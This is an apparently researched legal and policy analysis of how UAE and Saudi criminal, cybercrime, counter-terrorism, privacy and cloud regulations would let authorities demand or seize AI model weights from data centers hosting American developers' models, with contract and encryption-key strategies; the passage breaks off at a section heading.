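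Article 8 of the law also makes it a crime to take or copy a commercial establishment's confidential data without permission, punishable by at least five years in prison and a fine of up to 3 million dirhams. This would help if a rogue employee sold the weights, but probably not if an official took them under a valid order, because the order supplies the permission. An American developer with no Emirati licence may not be covered, because the law defines an establishment as one licensed by an authority inside the UAE.

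### Telecommunications and cloud rules

The telecommunications law, Federal Decree-Law 3 of 2003, requires companies to hold a licence from the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA) to run a public network or sell telecommunications services. The UAE chapter of Chambers' *TMT 2026* (2026), by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, explains that licence holders must meet the TDRA's conditions on security and lawful access. The state can therefore require a phone company to be able to intercept calls before a prosecutor asks for a particular one.

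The law makes it an offence to copy or disclose the content of communications without a legal right to do so. The Constitution also guarantees the secrecy of correspondence, but only "in accordance with the law," as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) notes in its UAE chapter. So interception that follows the criminal procedure law does not breach the guarantee.

A company that only rents out computers may not need a telecommunications licence, but its machines must connect to users through a licensed carrier, which must give the authorities access under the terms of its own licence. If the developer encrypts the traffic between its users and its model, a tap on the carrier's line should yield little readable data. The authorities would then need help from someone who controls the machines.

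Al Tamimi's February 2026 chapter describes no single statute for cloud services or AI. Cloud companies must follow the data protection law, industry-specific rules and government policies. The 2025 federal digital laws that the chapter discusses concern banking and children's online safety. The main document for cloud services is a national security policy from the UAE Cybersecurity Council, which sets expectations for data location, access controls and forensic work after an incident. The Council's policies formally address federal bodies and critical infrastructure, but Chambers calls them "de facto codes of conduct" for other sensitive projects.

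Rules for the internet of things (connected devices such as meters, vehicles and cameras) go further. The TDRA requires providers to register and to have a representative physically present in the country who deals with the regulator and law enforcement. Encryption must be compatible with lawful inspection. According to Chambers, companies that process the data must also build in technical means of inspecting what they store. A hosted AI model is not normally an internet-of-things service, but these rules show that the UAE is willing to require inspectable systems in advance, and it could extend the same conditions to large AI data centers.

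When a bank moves important work to a cloud provider, the central bank's rules also require access for the regulator and for auditors. This access covers the bank's own data, so it should not extend to an AI developer's files on neighboring machines. But a bank that uses the developer's model may ask for wider inspection rights than the developer wants to give.

### What the data protection law leaves out

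The UAE's federal data protection law, Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, does not apply to government data, to government authorities that control or process personal data, or to security and judicial authorities. Cloud customers often look to data protection law for limits on disclosure, but a person whose messages the police have obtained cannot use this law to make the police justify or delete the copy. The law does resemble European law in many respects, with rules on consent, security and people's access to their own data.

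When an operator answers a request, the law still requires it to have a valid reason to disclose someone's personal data, such as compliance with a legal obligation. An order under Article 76 would supply that reason, but an informal request from an official might not, so the operator would have grounds to ask for a written order.

Enforcement is also incomplete. In February, Al Tamimi's chapter still described the UAE Data Office, the regulator meant to hear complaints, as not yet operational. The law covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Chambers notes that the UAE's privacy laws do not address intellectual property in other kinds of data, so a developer would have to look elsewhere to protect a model as a business asset.

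### The financial free zones

The two financial free zones, DIFC and ADGM, have English-style commercial law and courts that work in English, so foreign companies often prefer them. Both are business districts without room for a 5-gigawatt campus, so a developer is more likely to deal with a company registered in one of them than to keep its model on a machine there.

The zones are exempt only from federal civil and commercial law, which covers matters such as contracts, companies and debts. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) explains that all other federal laws apply in DIFC and ADGM under the Constitution. These include criminal law, so a prosecutor has the same powers in a DIFC office as in one outside the zone. A developer could sue the operator in the DIFC courts for breaking a contract, but those courts have no criminal jurisdiction and could not cancel a prosecutor's order. ADGM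 posts a copy of the *Federal Decree-Law of 2021 on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* on its website, which is consistent with federal criminal law applying there.

The exemption from federal civil law comes from Federal Law 8 of 2004, according to International Tax Review's *UAE Civil Transactions Law 2025*. The UAE's many other free zones have rules on matters such as company registration and licensing, but data centers there are still subject to both federal civil and criminal law.

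On 29 November 2026 the government announced a new decree-law on financial free zones. Al Bayan's *حكومة الإمارات تصدر مرسوماً بقانون اتحادي في شأن المناطق الحرة المالية* (2026), which carries the state news agency's account, describes the same division between civil and commercial law and other federal law. It adds that a federal law can apply in the zones if its text expressly says so. The federal government could therefore apply a new data center rule in DIFC or ADGM even if lawyers would otherwise classify the rule as commercial. The announcement did not give the decree-law's number or start date, or make clear whether it replaces the 2004 law. Federal criminal powers apply in the zones either way, because neither law exempts the zones from them.

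The new decree-law will also let companies in the zones do business in the rest of the country without an office there, the change that Jain (2026) emphasized in *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland*. The relevant authorities will set the terms, which would give them another way to put pressure on operators that do business there.

#### How companies in the zones should answer requests

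DIFC has the more detailed rule on government requests. Article 28 of its Data Protection Law (Law 5 of 2020) covers requests for personal data from any public authority with power over a company or its corporate group. As enacted, it requires the company to take reasonable care to establish that the request is valid and proportionate. The company must also assess the risk to the people concerned and reduce it where appropriate, for example by removing details the authority does not need. Where reasonably practicable, it should obtain a written and binding assurance that the authority will respect those people's rights. A company that holds the data for a customer should give the customer reasonable notice before disclosing it, if the law allows.

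This is more than the federal statutes offer, and it gives an operator a legal reason to slow down, ask questions and warn its customer. But it applies only to personal data, and it does not excuse a company from obeying a federal criminal order. A prosecutor who declined to give an assurance could still use Article 76. Federal confidentiality rules could also prohibit the operator from notifying its customer.

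According to Thomson Reuters' *Key Legal Updates in the UAE*, DIFC amended its data protection law and ADGM issued new data protection rules in 2025. Under the amended DIFC law, people can sue for compensation in the DIFC courts if a company mishandles their data. DIFC's scheduled fines range from $10,000 to $100,000. An operator that gives personal data to anyone who claims to be an official may therefore face a fine or a compensation claim.

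ADGM's Data Protection Regulations 2021 apply to processing connected with an establishment in that zone. Like the DIFC and federal laws, they allow a company to process personal data to meet a legal obligation, so it can rely on a binding order when it hands the data over. A company that breaks the regulations can face a fine of up to $28 million, far more than in DIFC, so it has reason to check whether a request is binding.

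In a guide to DIFC law last reviewed around May 2023, the law firm Baker McKenzie answered "No, not expressly" when asked whether any local law would require a cloud provider to disclose the data it hosts. It noted one special case, in which firms under DIFC's financial regulator must write the regulator's right of access to certain information into their contracts with suppliers. It added that in practice the police have broad rights to require data when they investigate alleged offences, and that the security agencies have even broader rights when they perceive a risk to national security.

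The two parts of that answer are compatible, because if a federal prosecutor can demand an item from anyone who possesses it, no DIFC statute has to mention cloud providers. The guide is more than three years old and does not cover the 2025 amendments or the new decree-law. But the criminal procedure law was already in force when the firm reviewed it, and the November announcement described no new limit on police powers in the zones.

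### The security agencies

Two agencies matter most to a data center. The State Security Apparatus is the domestic security service and operates under a 2003 federal law. The Signals Intelligence Agency's field includes electronic communications and network security. Federal Decree-Law 3 of 2012 established it as the National Electronic Security Authority.

An operator that receives an Article 76 order can look up who may issue it and what happens if it refuses. Both are much harder to establish for a demand from a security agency. Baker McKenzie describes the agencies' rights as a matter of practice and does not name the law behind them, the official who must approve a demand, or a court that could review it. The test of a "perceived" risk, as the firm describes it, also leaves much to the agency's judgment. A company outside the government has little chance of showing that the agency perceived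 the risk wrongly, particularly if the evidence is secret.

The agencies may not need special powers in every case. The criminal procedure law allows other laws and decrees to grant judicial police status, so the agencies' staff could have it. The agencies can also refer a matter to prosecutors. Many offences in the cybercrime law count as crimes against state security, and Article 71 adds any other offence under that law committed for the benefit of a foreign country. An administrator who hid evidence at the request of a foreign government might therefore face a state security charge. Under Article 68 of the criminal procedure law, a prosecutor's authorization is valid in every emirate for offences that only federal courts can try, so investigators would not need separate permission in Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

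Authorities sometimes request information without issuing a formal order. Baker McKenzie reports that several banks have adopted protocols for sharing information informally with the police to help detect fraud. An AI data center could use a similar protocol to decide in advance who receives a request, which lawyer reviews it, and whether anyone on the night shift may act on it alone. This would help most when an official asks for more than the law allows but would accept a refusal, and would help little when an agency is prepared to arrest the person who refuses.

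### Emergencies and expropriation

The Constitution protects private property, but Article 21 lets the state take it for the public benefit if the state follows the law and pays just compensation. Article 39 prohibits general confiscation and requires a court judgment before the state can confiscate an individual's property as a punishment. Under Article 56 of the cybercrime law, for example, a convicted offender forfeits the devices and programs used in the crime, subject to the rights of people who acted in good faith.

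These rules require the state to have a reason and to pay, but they give the owner no right to keep the property once the state has met both conditions. The state could take a building or its machines under these rules, including the drives inside. Both investment law and Emirati law affect what compensation a foreign company could claim.

Martial law would widen the state's options. Under Article 146 of the Constitution, the president can declare it by decree in cases of necessity defined by statute, with the approval of the cabinet and the Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates. The Federal National Council, the UAE's advisory parliament, must be notified at its next meeting but does not have to consent. Article 145 allows the state to suspend parts of the Constitution only while martial law is in force and within the limits of the law that governs it.

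Martial law could suspend the constitutional guarantees of property and secret correspondence. A developer that relies on them should therefore check what its hosting contract lets it do before martial law takes effect, such as withdrawing the decryption keys when a war begins. After that, an official could order the operator's staff to keep the machines running.

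## What Saudi law lets authorities demand

Saudi prosecutors, like Emirati ones, can search a data center or demand evidence from a company without asking a judge. At most, they need a more senior prosecutor's approval. In terrorism cases, the attorney general can also order access to electronic records, and the law defines terrorism broadly. A separate rule appears to bar cloud companies from giving a customer's data to anyone else unless Saudi law requires it, so an operator can refuse an informal request but not a valid order.

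Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the DIFC or ADGM, though a draft law on data embassies could put some sites under another state's law. The Basic Law of Governance, which the king issued in 1992, is the closest thing the kingdom has to a constitution. Courts apply both Islamic law and statutes, so a judge may be able to punish conduct even if no statute sets a penalty for it.

### Searches and orders to hand things over

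The main statute is the Law of Criminal Procedure. The investment ministry's English version (MISA, *Law of Criminal Procedure*, 2013) mostly uses the prosecution service's old name, the Bureau of Investigation and Public Prosecution. In 2017 the king renamed the service the Public Prosecution and made it answer directly to him. The attorney general heads it, and the law calls the members who run its cases "investigators".

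Under Article 42, an investigator can issue a warrant to search any place that isn't a home, as long as the warrant states reasons. Officers may look only for items relevant to the crime under investigation, but if they come across something that helps solve another crime, they must seize that too (Article 46). Investigators can also bring in outside experts (Article 76), who could include engineers able to copy data from servers.

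An operator might benefit from Article 41, which extends the privacy of a home to "any fenced area" and could cover a data center campus. If a court accepted that reading, officers would normally have to start the search in daylight, with the owner or a representative present (Articles 47 and 52). If the campus didn't belong to the accused, they would also need strong indications that searching it would help the investigation (Article 55). The argument may well fail, since nobody lives in a data center. Even if it succeeded, the search would not need a judge's approval, because the prosecution authorizes searches of homes too.

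Article 85 lets an investigator have the company find the evidence. The investigator must have evidence that someone holds items relevant to the crime, and must ask the head of the department to order that person to deliver them or give the investigator access to them. An operator might therefore have to let officials look through a system instead of copying files for them. A UAE prosecutor can issue a similar order alone, while a Saudi investigator needs the approval of another official in the same service.

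The attorney general must approve the monitoring of communications. Article 57 covers letters, parcels and telephone calls, and each order lasts up to ten days, though the attorney general can keep renewing it. According to Gulf News, the Public Prosecution has said that monitoring must relate to a crime that actually occurred. Article 56 also protects "other means of communication", but Article 57 mentions only telephone conversations when it authorizes recording. A lawyer could therefore argue that Article 57 does not allow officials to record what people type into a chatbot, though that argument would be much weaker in a terrorism case.

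The table sets out the main powers to obtain data. None requires a judge's approval in advance.

| Power | Who approves it | Ground | Objection or notice | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a place other than a home (Art. 42) | An investigator | Reasons stated in the warrant | Ask the investigator to return seized items, then appeal to the head of the department (Art. 60) | Officers can search without its help |
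| Order someone to deliver items or give access (Art. 85) | Head of the investigator's department | Evidence that the person has relevant items | None in the article | No penalty in the article |
| Seize correspondence or record calls (Art. 57) | Attorney general | Useful in solving a crime | The accused or addressee learns what mail officials seized, unless this would harm the investigation (Art. 59) | No penalty in the article |
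| Access, intercept or seize electronic records (counter-terrorism law, Art. 8) | Attorney general | A link to a crime under that law | None in the article | No penalty in the article |

### Refusing, objecting and warning the customer

The lack of a stated penalty should give an operator little reassurance, because Saudi judges can impose discretionary punishments, known as *ta'zir*, for conduct that violates Islamic law even when no statute sets a sentence. A company therefore can't look up the maximum fine before deciding whether to defy an Article 85 order. The investigator can also respond to a refusal by issuing a search warrant.

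Employees face greater risk than the company does. An investigator can summon anyone for questioning, or order the person's arrest if the investigation requires it (Article 103). Prosecutors can hold an administrator they accuse of a crime for up to 180 days before they have to involve a court (Article 114), compared with about three weeks in the UAE. A detainee can appeal, but only to senior prosecutors, who have five days to decide (Article 115). An investigator can also cut a detainee off from everyone except a lawyer or other representative for up to 60 days (Article 119).

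The law requires the investigator to notify the employer promptly after deciding to keep an employee in detention (Article 36). If the employee is a data center administrator, the operator could then cancel that person's passwords. A hosting contract could require the operator to tell the developer immediately, as far as the law allows, so that the developer could stop sending decryption keys to the site.

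Someone who wants seized drives back must first ask the investigator. If the investigator refuses, they can appeal to the head of the same department. Courts have a larger role when people disagree about who is entitled to the items (Article 90), and a person with a claim can go to court even after the investigator has ordered the items returned (Article 89). Investigators normally return items to whoever had them when they were seized (Article 87). In a hosting arrangement, that would be the operator or the local site owner, so the developer's contract should require that party to reclaim the drives and return them to the developer.

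Two other rules could help the developer. Officers must, whenever possible, seal what they seize, and they may break the seals only in front of the accused or the person who had the items, unless that person is summoned and doesn't appear (Articles 50 and 51). The operator could therefore learn when officials open the drives, but it might not learn what they copy.

Article 61 matters more because it forbids the investigator, and anyone else who learns about seized items through the search, to benefit from the information or disclose it to a third party, except as the law provides. An investigator who took a model as evidence could not legally give it to Humain just because the company would find it useful. The rule would be hard to enforce, however, because the article makes the investigator liable without setting a penalty, and a developer in California might never discover a violation.

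The same article makes it risky for an operator to warn the developer, since the operator's staff may also have learned about the seizure through the search. Article 68 also requires secrecy from people connected with an investigation through their position or profession, and makes anyone who breaches it liable. As with the similar Emirati rule, it is unclear whether this covers a company that only receives an order. A cautious local manager would probably say nothing, and neither article gives the operator an express right to tell its customer.

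### Cybercrime and terrorism

As in the UAE, these powers depend on a criminal investigation, but broadly worded offences give prosecutors many grounds to open one. Article 6 of the Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 punishes people who produce, send or store material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals (about $800,000).

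Because the article covers storage, an operator may worry about its own liability for what customers keep on its machines. The previous cloud framework gave it a clearer defense by stating that hosting illegal content did not by itself make a cloud company criminally responsible, and it specifically named the Anti-Cyber Crime Law. O'Connell's *Saudi Arabia's 'Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework' is no more… or is it?* explains that the 2023 regulations dropped that reference. They still protect cloud companies, but "without prejudice to applicable laws," so an operator that is less sure of its defense has more reason to cooperate with prosecutors.

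Under Article 13, a court can confiscate equipment and software used to commit a cybercrime, subject to the rights of people who acted in good faith. It can also close the place that provided the service if the owner knew about the crime. Article 14 requires the communications regulator to give the security agencies technical help during investigations and trials. The same regulator registers cloud and data center companies, so investigators in a dispute with an operator could ask for help from the body that controls the operator's right to do business.

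The law also punishes intercepting data on a network with up to a year in prison and a fine of up to 500,000 riyals (about $133,000), according to Mondaq's *Bilingual Anti Cyber Crime Law in Saudi Arabia 2024*. The Arabic text limits the offence to people who act without a valid legal justification, so it would not cover an official with a proper order.

#### The counter-terrorism law

The wording of Saudi Arabia's 2017 counter-terrorism law covers data centers much more clearly than that of the criminal procedure law. Article 8, as published in the online rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), lets the attorney general order access to records, messages and "information and documents saved in electronic systems." Officials can intercept, seize and record this material. The order must give reasons and relate to a crime under the same law. Unlike Article 57 of the criminal procedure law,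 Article 8 contains no ten-day limit.

Article 9 allows the prosecution to order an urgent seizure of money or property it suspects is connected to such a crime, without telling the owner first. This includes "instrumentalities," the things used to commit the crime. If a group had planned an attack using a hosted chatbot, prosecutors might argue that the machines running it were instrumentalities. They would not have to suspect the developer of anything.

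The law defines terrorism to include acts intended to disturb public order or undermine the stability of the state, and it doesn't require violence. Human rights groups have long objected to this breadth because of its effect on dissidents. For an operator, it means the attorney general can use his power over electronic records in many cases that an American company would not consider terrorism. The law is also harsher on individual suspects. Prosecutors can hold them for up to 12 months before a court has to approve more time, and can keep them out of contact with the outside world for up to 90 days.

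### The Presidency of State Security

The king created the Presidency of State Security, the domestic security service, in 2017 by taking intelligence and counter-terrorism units out of the interior ministry. It answers to the prime minister, who since 2022 has been Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. He also chairs the Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain. As in Abu Dhabi, one senior figure therefore has authority over both a security service and the owner of some of the sites.

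At other sites the Presidency would have to deal with a company that might refuse. Article 112 of the criminal procedure law names the Presidency, requiring the public prosecutor to agree with it and the interior ministry on a list of major crimes that call for detention, but gives it no power to demand data. Article 26 is more useful to the Presidency because it allows officers of "all military sectors," along with agencies that other laws assign to investigate, to carry out preliminary criminal investigations. State security officers could act under that article, and an investigator can also delegate specific tasks to them in writing, including searches (Articles 66 and 67).

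An operator that receives a demand directly from the Presidency should therefore ask which law authorizes it and whether a prosecutor has signed an order. The answers matter because the cloud rules seem to allow disclosure only where Saudi law requires it. But an employee in Riyadh who asks takes a personal risk that a lawyer abroad does not. A company could reduce that risk by requiring local staff to pass every demand to a legal team outside the country, so that nobody on site has the authority to accept or refuse.

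### Emergencies and expropriation

Article 61 of the Basic Law lets the king declare a state of emergency, a general mobilization or war. Article 62 lets him take urgent measures against a danger to the kingdom's territory, its people's security or the work of its institutions. Unlike the UAE's rules on martial law, neither article requires anyone else's approval. During a war or an emergency, Article 82 allows the state to temporarily suspend most of the Basic Law's provisions, including its protections for property and private correspondence.

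In normal times, Article 18 allows the state to take private property only in the public interest and with fair compensation. Article 19 requires a court judgment to confiscate property as a punishment. A 2003 statute set out procedures for taking real estate and for occupying it temporarily, so the state could occupy a building without a full emergency. The statute did not clearly give the state the computers inside, let alone the files on them. But a state occupying the building would control the doors, power and network connection, so the operator would have trouble removing its machines and might have to keep them running.

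### Privacy rules and their exceptions

Article 40 of the Basic Law protects letters, telegrams and telephone calls from surveillance, except where statute allows it. According to a Saudi Gazette summary, the Telecommunications and Information Technology Law of 2022 similarly bars anyone from listening to, viewing or recording calls and information on public networks "except in cases specified by the regulations." That exception allows for orders under the criminal procedure and counter-terrorism laws. Under the 2022 law, the regulator can also impose fines of up to 25 million riyals (about $6.7 million).

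The Personal Data Protection Law of 2021 gives authorities at least as much discretion. Article 15 allows a company to disclose personal data without the person's consent to a public body that needs it for security, the public interest or a judicial matter, or to carry out another law. Lexology's *In Depth Technology Media and Telecommunications Saudi Arabia* notes that the Saudi Data & AI Authority, which enforces the law, has issued guidelines on disclosure. The authority is also the government's lead agency for AI, so it has an interest in how the AI sector develops as well as in people's privacy.

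Article 15 allows an operator to hand over data when an official cites security without an order, but doesn't require it to. This leaves an operator that wants to refuse in a weak position, because it can't tell the official that the privacy law forbids disclosure. The cloud regulations may give it better grounds for refusing.

### The rules for cloud companies

In October 2023, the regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), replaced the third version of an older cloud framework with the *Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations* (2023). According to CST, they took effect on 10 October, two days after the decision to issue them.

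Under the older framework, a cloud company could not give its customers' data to a third party, or let anyone else do so, unless Saudi law required disclosure. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework (CCRF) in Saudi Arabia* (2021), these protections covered all electronic data a customer stored, not just personal data. That is broader than the comparable rule in DIFC, and it would have covered a developer's files.

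The 2023 regulations very probably keep this ban on disclosure. O'Connell compared them with the old framework clause by clause and found that most changes concerned form. The substantive changes affected cybersecurity duties, breach notices, the protection for hosting illegal content, and some contract terms. None affected the ban, and a change to it would have been hard to miss. Song and Yates, in *Korean IT Expansion in Saudi Arabia*, also list customer data protection among the duties that the current regulations impose on cloud services in the kingdom. A developer negotiating a contract should still have a Saudi lawyer confirm the wording in the Arabic text, since so much depends on one exception.

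That exception has narrowed. According to Al Tamimi's *CITC’s New Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework in Saudi Arabia*, in 2018 a cloud company could also disclose data to comply with the law of the country where the customer was established. An operator could therefore have complied with a US order for an American developer's data. By 2021, Simmons & Simmons described an exception only for Saudi law. The narrower exception makes conflicts with US orders more likely.

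In practice, the rule should stop an operator from handing over a customer's files when an official asks informally, because the operator can reply that its regulator forbids disclosure without a legal requirement. An order under Article 85 of the criminal procedure law or Article 8 of the counter-terrorism law would presumably meet that requirement. The rule does not seem to require a court's approval, or to let the customer contest the order before the operator complies.

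#### Which customers the rules protect

A foreign developer can't assume that the ban protects it, because the regulations apply to cloud services for customers in Saudi Arabia, as Song and Yates explain. An American developer that signs a contract in the United States, has no Saudi office, and uses machines in Riyadh to serve people in India may not count as a customer in the kingdom.

Some duties have applied to any content in a Saudi data center, wherever the customer lived. Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia’s cloud computing regulatory framework 2.0*, describing the 2019 version, lists reporting major security breaches, removing illegal content and telling the authorities about violations of the Anti-Cyber Crime Law. O'Connell reports that the 2023 regulations removed breach reporting from this list. If they kept the other two duties, the developer in the example could be subject to takedown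 orders and reports to the authorities without the protection against disclosure.

The developer could set up a Saudi subsidiary to sign the contract, which would bring it more clearly within the rules. But the subsidiary would also give prosecutors another company to issue orders to and more employees to question. Copying the ban into the hosting contract would be safer, because it would bind the operator whether or not the regulations apply. The parties may be able to choose a foreign law for that contract, but their choice can't override the cloud regulations or other mandatory Saudi law, and O'Connell expects a Saudi court to apply Saudi law anyway.

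#### Moving data out and closing a site

According to Baker McKenzie's *Data localization and regulation of non-personal data* (2024), a cloud company needs consent from both the customer and CST, the Saudi regulator, before it transfers any data out of the kingdom. The developer will have a copy of the original model in the United States, but it may also have versions that it trained further in Riyadh, or records of how people used the model. If the operator feared a seizure and wanted to move these abroad, it would first need CST's consent.

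Because deleting data is different from transferring it, the consent rule would not prevent a developer from erasing its model or withholding the decryption key. Doing so after an investigation had started could still expose the developer to other charges, so it should arrange in advance for the machines to lose access automatically in specified circumstances, such as an unexplained loss of contact with the site.

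The owner of the building falls under the Data Centres Service Regulations, which CST introduced in August 2023. Abbas explains in *Dawn of the Data Centres* that their stated aim is to give cloud companies clear rules and fair competition when they rent space in Saudi data centers. The regulations cover a company that owns or rents a data center, controls it and sells others space, power and cooling for their machines. The company must register every site and renew each registration every three years. A cloud company that controls the data center or its critical systems needs a separate cloud registration. Humain could therefore need one kind of registration as a landlord and another if it sold computing time.

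Song and Yates list two duties of site owners that bear on a government demand. The owner must provide physical security and admit only authorized people, which should keep out an official without legal authority to enter, but not an officer with a search warrant. An owner that decides to close must tell customers within 15 days and keep serving them for at least three months, unless the contract provides otherwise. A developer that would prefer an immediate shutdown to a forced handover would need to write that into the contract.

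CST can suspend or revoke the registration of a company that breaks the data center rules, or fine it up to 25 million riyals. Under the older cloud framework, it could also order a cloud company to remove content and, when it found a violation, demand any reports or information it needed. An operator with a multibillion-dollar investment could afford the fine, but losing its registration would be much more serious because it could no longer sell the use of its machines in Saudi Arabia.

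### The cloud cybersecurity controls

The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* (2024), whose current version is CCC-2:2024, sets detailed security rules for some cloud companies and their customers. The rules influence who works in the data center, who holds the keys, and who can enter to inspect, but they do not authorize anyone to demand a customer's files.

#### Who has to follow them

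The controls bind a cloud company only if at least one of its customers is a Saudi government agency (inside or outside the kingdom), a company or subsidiary of such an agency, or a private company that owns, operates or hosts critical national infrastructure. The authority encourages everyone else to follow the controls but doesn't require it.

The document's examples of companies outside its scope include a provider that serves non-Saudi organizations outside the kingdom and has no government or critical infrastructure customers. An operator running a Saudi site for a single American developer would probably fit that description, and could then hire whom it liked and set its own rules on access. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Guide to Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) restates the scope without extending it to such companies.

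Most large American operators in Saudi Arabia will probably come under these rules before long. An operator that opens a cloud region in the kingdom will want ministries and state companies as customers, and serving just one of them brings it within the rules. Humain could also count as a government company if the authority takes that view of companies owned by the state's investment fund. The government might also classify a large AI data center as critical national infrastructure.

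Contracts can extend the controls further. Morgan Lewis' *Saudi Arabia Cloud Compliance Part 1* (2026) reports that government-linked and critical infrastructure customers often require their cloud company to accept the customers' own security duties. They also often expect support staff to be inside the kingdom, so they might reject an American operator's plan to run a Saudi site from Virginia.

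#### Saudi staff and background checks

Saudi nationals must fill the cybersecurity posts in a covered company's data centers in the kingdom (control 1-4-P-1-1). The 2026 guide gives cloud security engineers and security monitoring teams as examples. The control does not require every technician or administrator to be Saudi, and it does not apply to the company's staff abroad.

Even so, it puts Saudi citizens in some of the jobs that matter most when the government wants something from an operator. A security engineer may know where the weak points are, and a monitoring team would be among the first to notice someone copying a model. Saudis in those jobs would find it harder than Americans to leave the country if the authorities pressured them, because their families, property and careers are there. Employing local people is a common and reasonable aim for a government, and nothing in the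 controls suggests that the purpose here is to help the security services, but it still gives them more people they can pressure.

The company must also vet anyone working in the kingdom with access to its core cloud systems, before hiring them and periodically afterward (control 1-4-P-1-2). The guide mentions cloud administrators and the engineers who look after stored encryption keys. Like G42's staff screening, this vetting does little to stop an employee from following an order from the state.

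#### Customer approval and encryption keys

Control 2-2-P-1-9 requires the cloud company to get the customer's approval before it or its contractors access anything related to that customer. This could be the most valuable rule in the document for a developer, because any unapproved access would be a breach. A linked control (2-11-P-1-3) requires the company to record what its staff do on each customer's systems, so the developer could check for such access.

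But the approval rule might not cover a foreign developer, even at a site where the operator has to follow the controls. The document's definition of customers within its scope includes only government bodies and critical infrastructure companies. On a narrow reading, an operator that served both a ministry and an American developer would need the ministry's approval to access the ministry's data, but could access the developer's data without asking. The operator also has to keep its cloud service for government and critical infrastructure customers separate from its service for everyone else (2-3-P-1-9), which makes it easy to treat the two groups differently. The developer should therefore put the approval rule in its own contract. Neither the rule in the controls nor the one in the contract would block a search warrant, since the operator must also obey the kingdom's other laws.

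A covered cloud provider must make clear who owns each encryption key, keep records of how people use the keys, and have a secure way to recover a lost one (control 2-15-P-3). The control doesn't require the provider to own the keys or the customer to store them in Saudi Arabia, so a developer could keep its own keys in the United States and still use a covered provider.

For key recovery, the document suggests storing backup keys outside the cloud. If the operator holds a backup in Riyadh, officials can demand it there. The developer would do better to hold the only backup itself. It could lose the data if both copies of the key disappeared, but the original model would still be safe at home.

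The authority's 2020 draft would have gone further. It would have forbidden cloud companies to obey conflicting foreign laws and required them to report every year on their ability to decrypt customers' data, according to Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia’s Draft Cloud Cybersecurity Controls*. The government could have used those reports to identify which companies to ask for decrypted data. The current key management controls don't require such reports.

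#### Inspections

The authority checks compliance through companies' self-assessments, periodic reports and on-site audits. Under its 2026 guide, an auditor can also ask for any other evidence needed to show that a company has implemented the controls. This could reasonably include staff lists, access records, network diagrams and the procedures for handling keys.

This is a power to check security, and an auditor would have no obvious reason to copy a customer's model. But the records would show which administrators can reach the machines, where the keys are and how the operator detects copying. If the authority shared the records with prosecutors or the Presidency of State Security, an investigator could use them to address an order to the right person. A developer could limit what an audit reveals by keeping its own key arrangements out of the operator's files and asking the operator to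 notify it before each inspection.

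## Whether these laws reach model weights, and what an operator could hand over

Emirati and Saudi laws define data broadly enough to include model weights, and prosecutors in both countries could probably demand a drive that holds them. But none of the main statutes mentions trained AI models, and no published ruling in either country seems to have applied them to one, so these conclusions are inferences from the wording. In Saudi Arabia, the Arabic text prevails over the English translations. Even a valid order might not give the authorities a working model, because many of the people they could compel to help don't have a readable copy.

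### How the laws define data, programs and evidence

The UAE government's translation of the cybercrime law defines data as facts, instructions, measurements and similar material in the form of "digits, characters, words, symbols" or anything else that people or computers process. Model weights easily fit this definition because they are digits that a computer processes. Saudi Arabia's *Anti-Cyber Crime Law* (2007) also covers anything computers can save or process, "such as numbers, letters, codes."

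Both definitions come from laws that mainly create offences. A prosecutor looking for evidence would normally use the criminal procedure laws instead, which refer more often to items, papers and "chattels" (movable property). A drive is clearly an item, but this is less obvious for a file, because the operator can hand over a copy and keep the original.

| Law | What it covers | Do weights fit? |
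|---|---|---|
| UAE criminal procedure law, Art. 73 (searches) | "information systems, computer programs, or any technical means" | Yes, as part of the system |
| UAE criminal procedure law, Art. 76 (orders) | "any item required to be seized or reviewed" | A drive does; a file on its own probably does |
| UAE cybercrime law, Art. 1 (digital evidence) | Electronic information with "probative force or value" | Only if they help to prove something |
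| Saudi criminal procedure law, Art. 85 (orders) | "items relevant to the crime," or access to them | A drive does; a file on its own probably does |
| Saudi counter-terrorism law, Art. 8 | Information saved in electronic systems | Yes |
| Saudi Anti-Cyber Crime Law, Art. 1 (computer programs) | "commands and data" that make a computer perform a function | Probably, together with the software that runs them |

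Article 76 of the Emirati law probably reaches files as well as physical objects, because it covers things a prosecutor wants to review as well as things to seize, and Article 73 treats programs and information systems as things to search. A developer who argued that Article 76 reaches only physical objects would achieve little, since the prosecutor could demand the drive that holds the files instead. The Saudi wording suits files better because an order can require access to an item without its delivery.

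Saudi Arabia's *Law of Evidence* (2021) requires digital evidence to be "retrievable or obtainable in a comprehensible form," which might help the developer. Encrypted weights don't meet that requirement until someone decrypts them. Even then, nobody can make sense of a trillion numbers by reading them, but anyone can query the model and read its answers. A developer could therefore argue that the answers are the evidence, and that officials should query the model without copying it. The law applies only to civil and commercial cases, so a criminal investigator could ignore the argument.

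### Why privacy law gives weights little shelter

The UAE's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) defines "data" in almost the same words as the cybercrime law, so the term covers weights too. But the law protects only personal data, as does Saudi Arabia's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025). Most of what a model's weights encode, such as grammar or how to write code, is not about any particular person.

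Weights are mainly a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes care to keep from them. They also fit the Emirati cybercrime law's definition of confidential information, which covers anything that outsiders may not access without permission. But trade secret rules mostly restrain people who act without authority, so they would not block a valid order.

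In lawsuits between businesses, Article 36 of the Saudi evidence law lets a company ask the court to make its opponent produce a document, but only if access would not violate a trade secret. A local AI company that sued an American developer would therefore have trouble obtaining the developer's weights through the lawsuit. The Saudi criminal procedure law has no matching exception for an investigator's order. A judge might conclude that legislators chose not to limit investigators in this way, though the criminal procedure law is eight years older and its drafters may not have considered the issue.

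#### Models that memorize personal data

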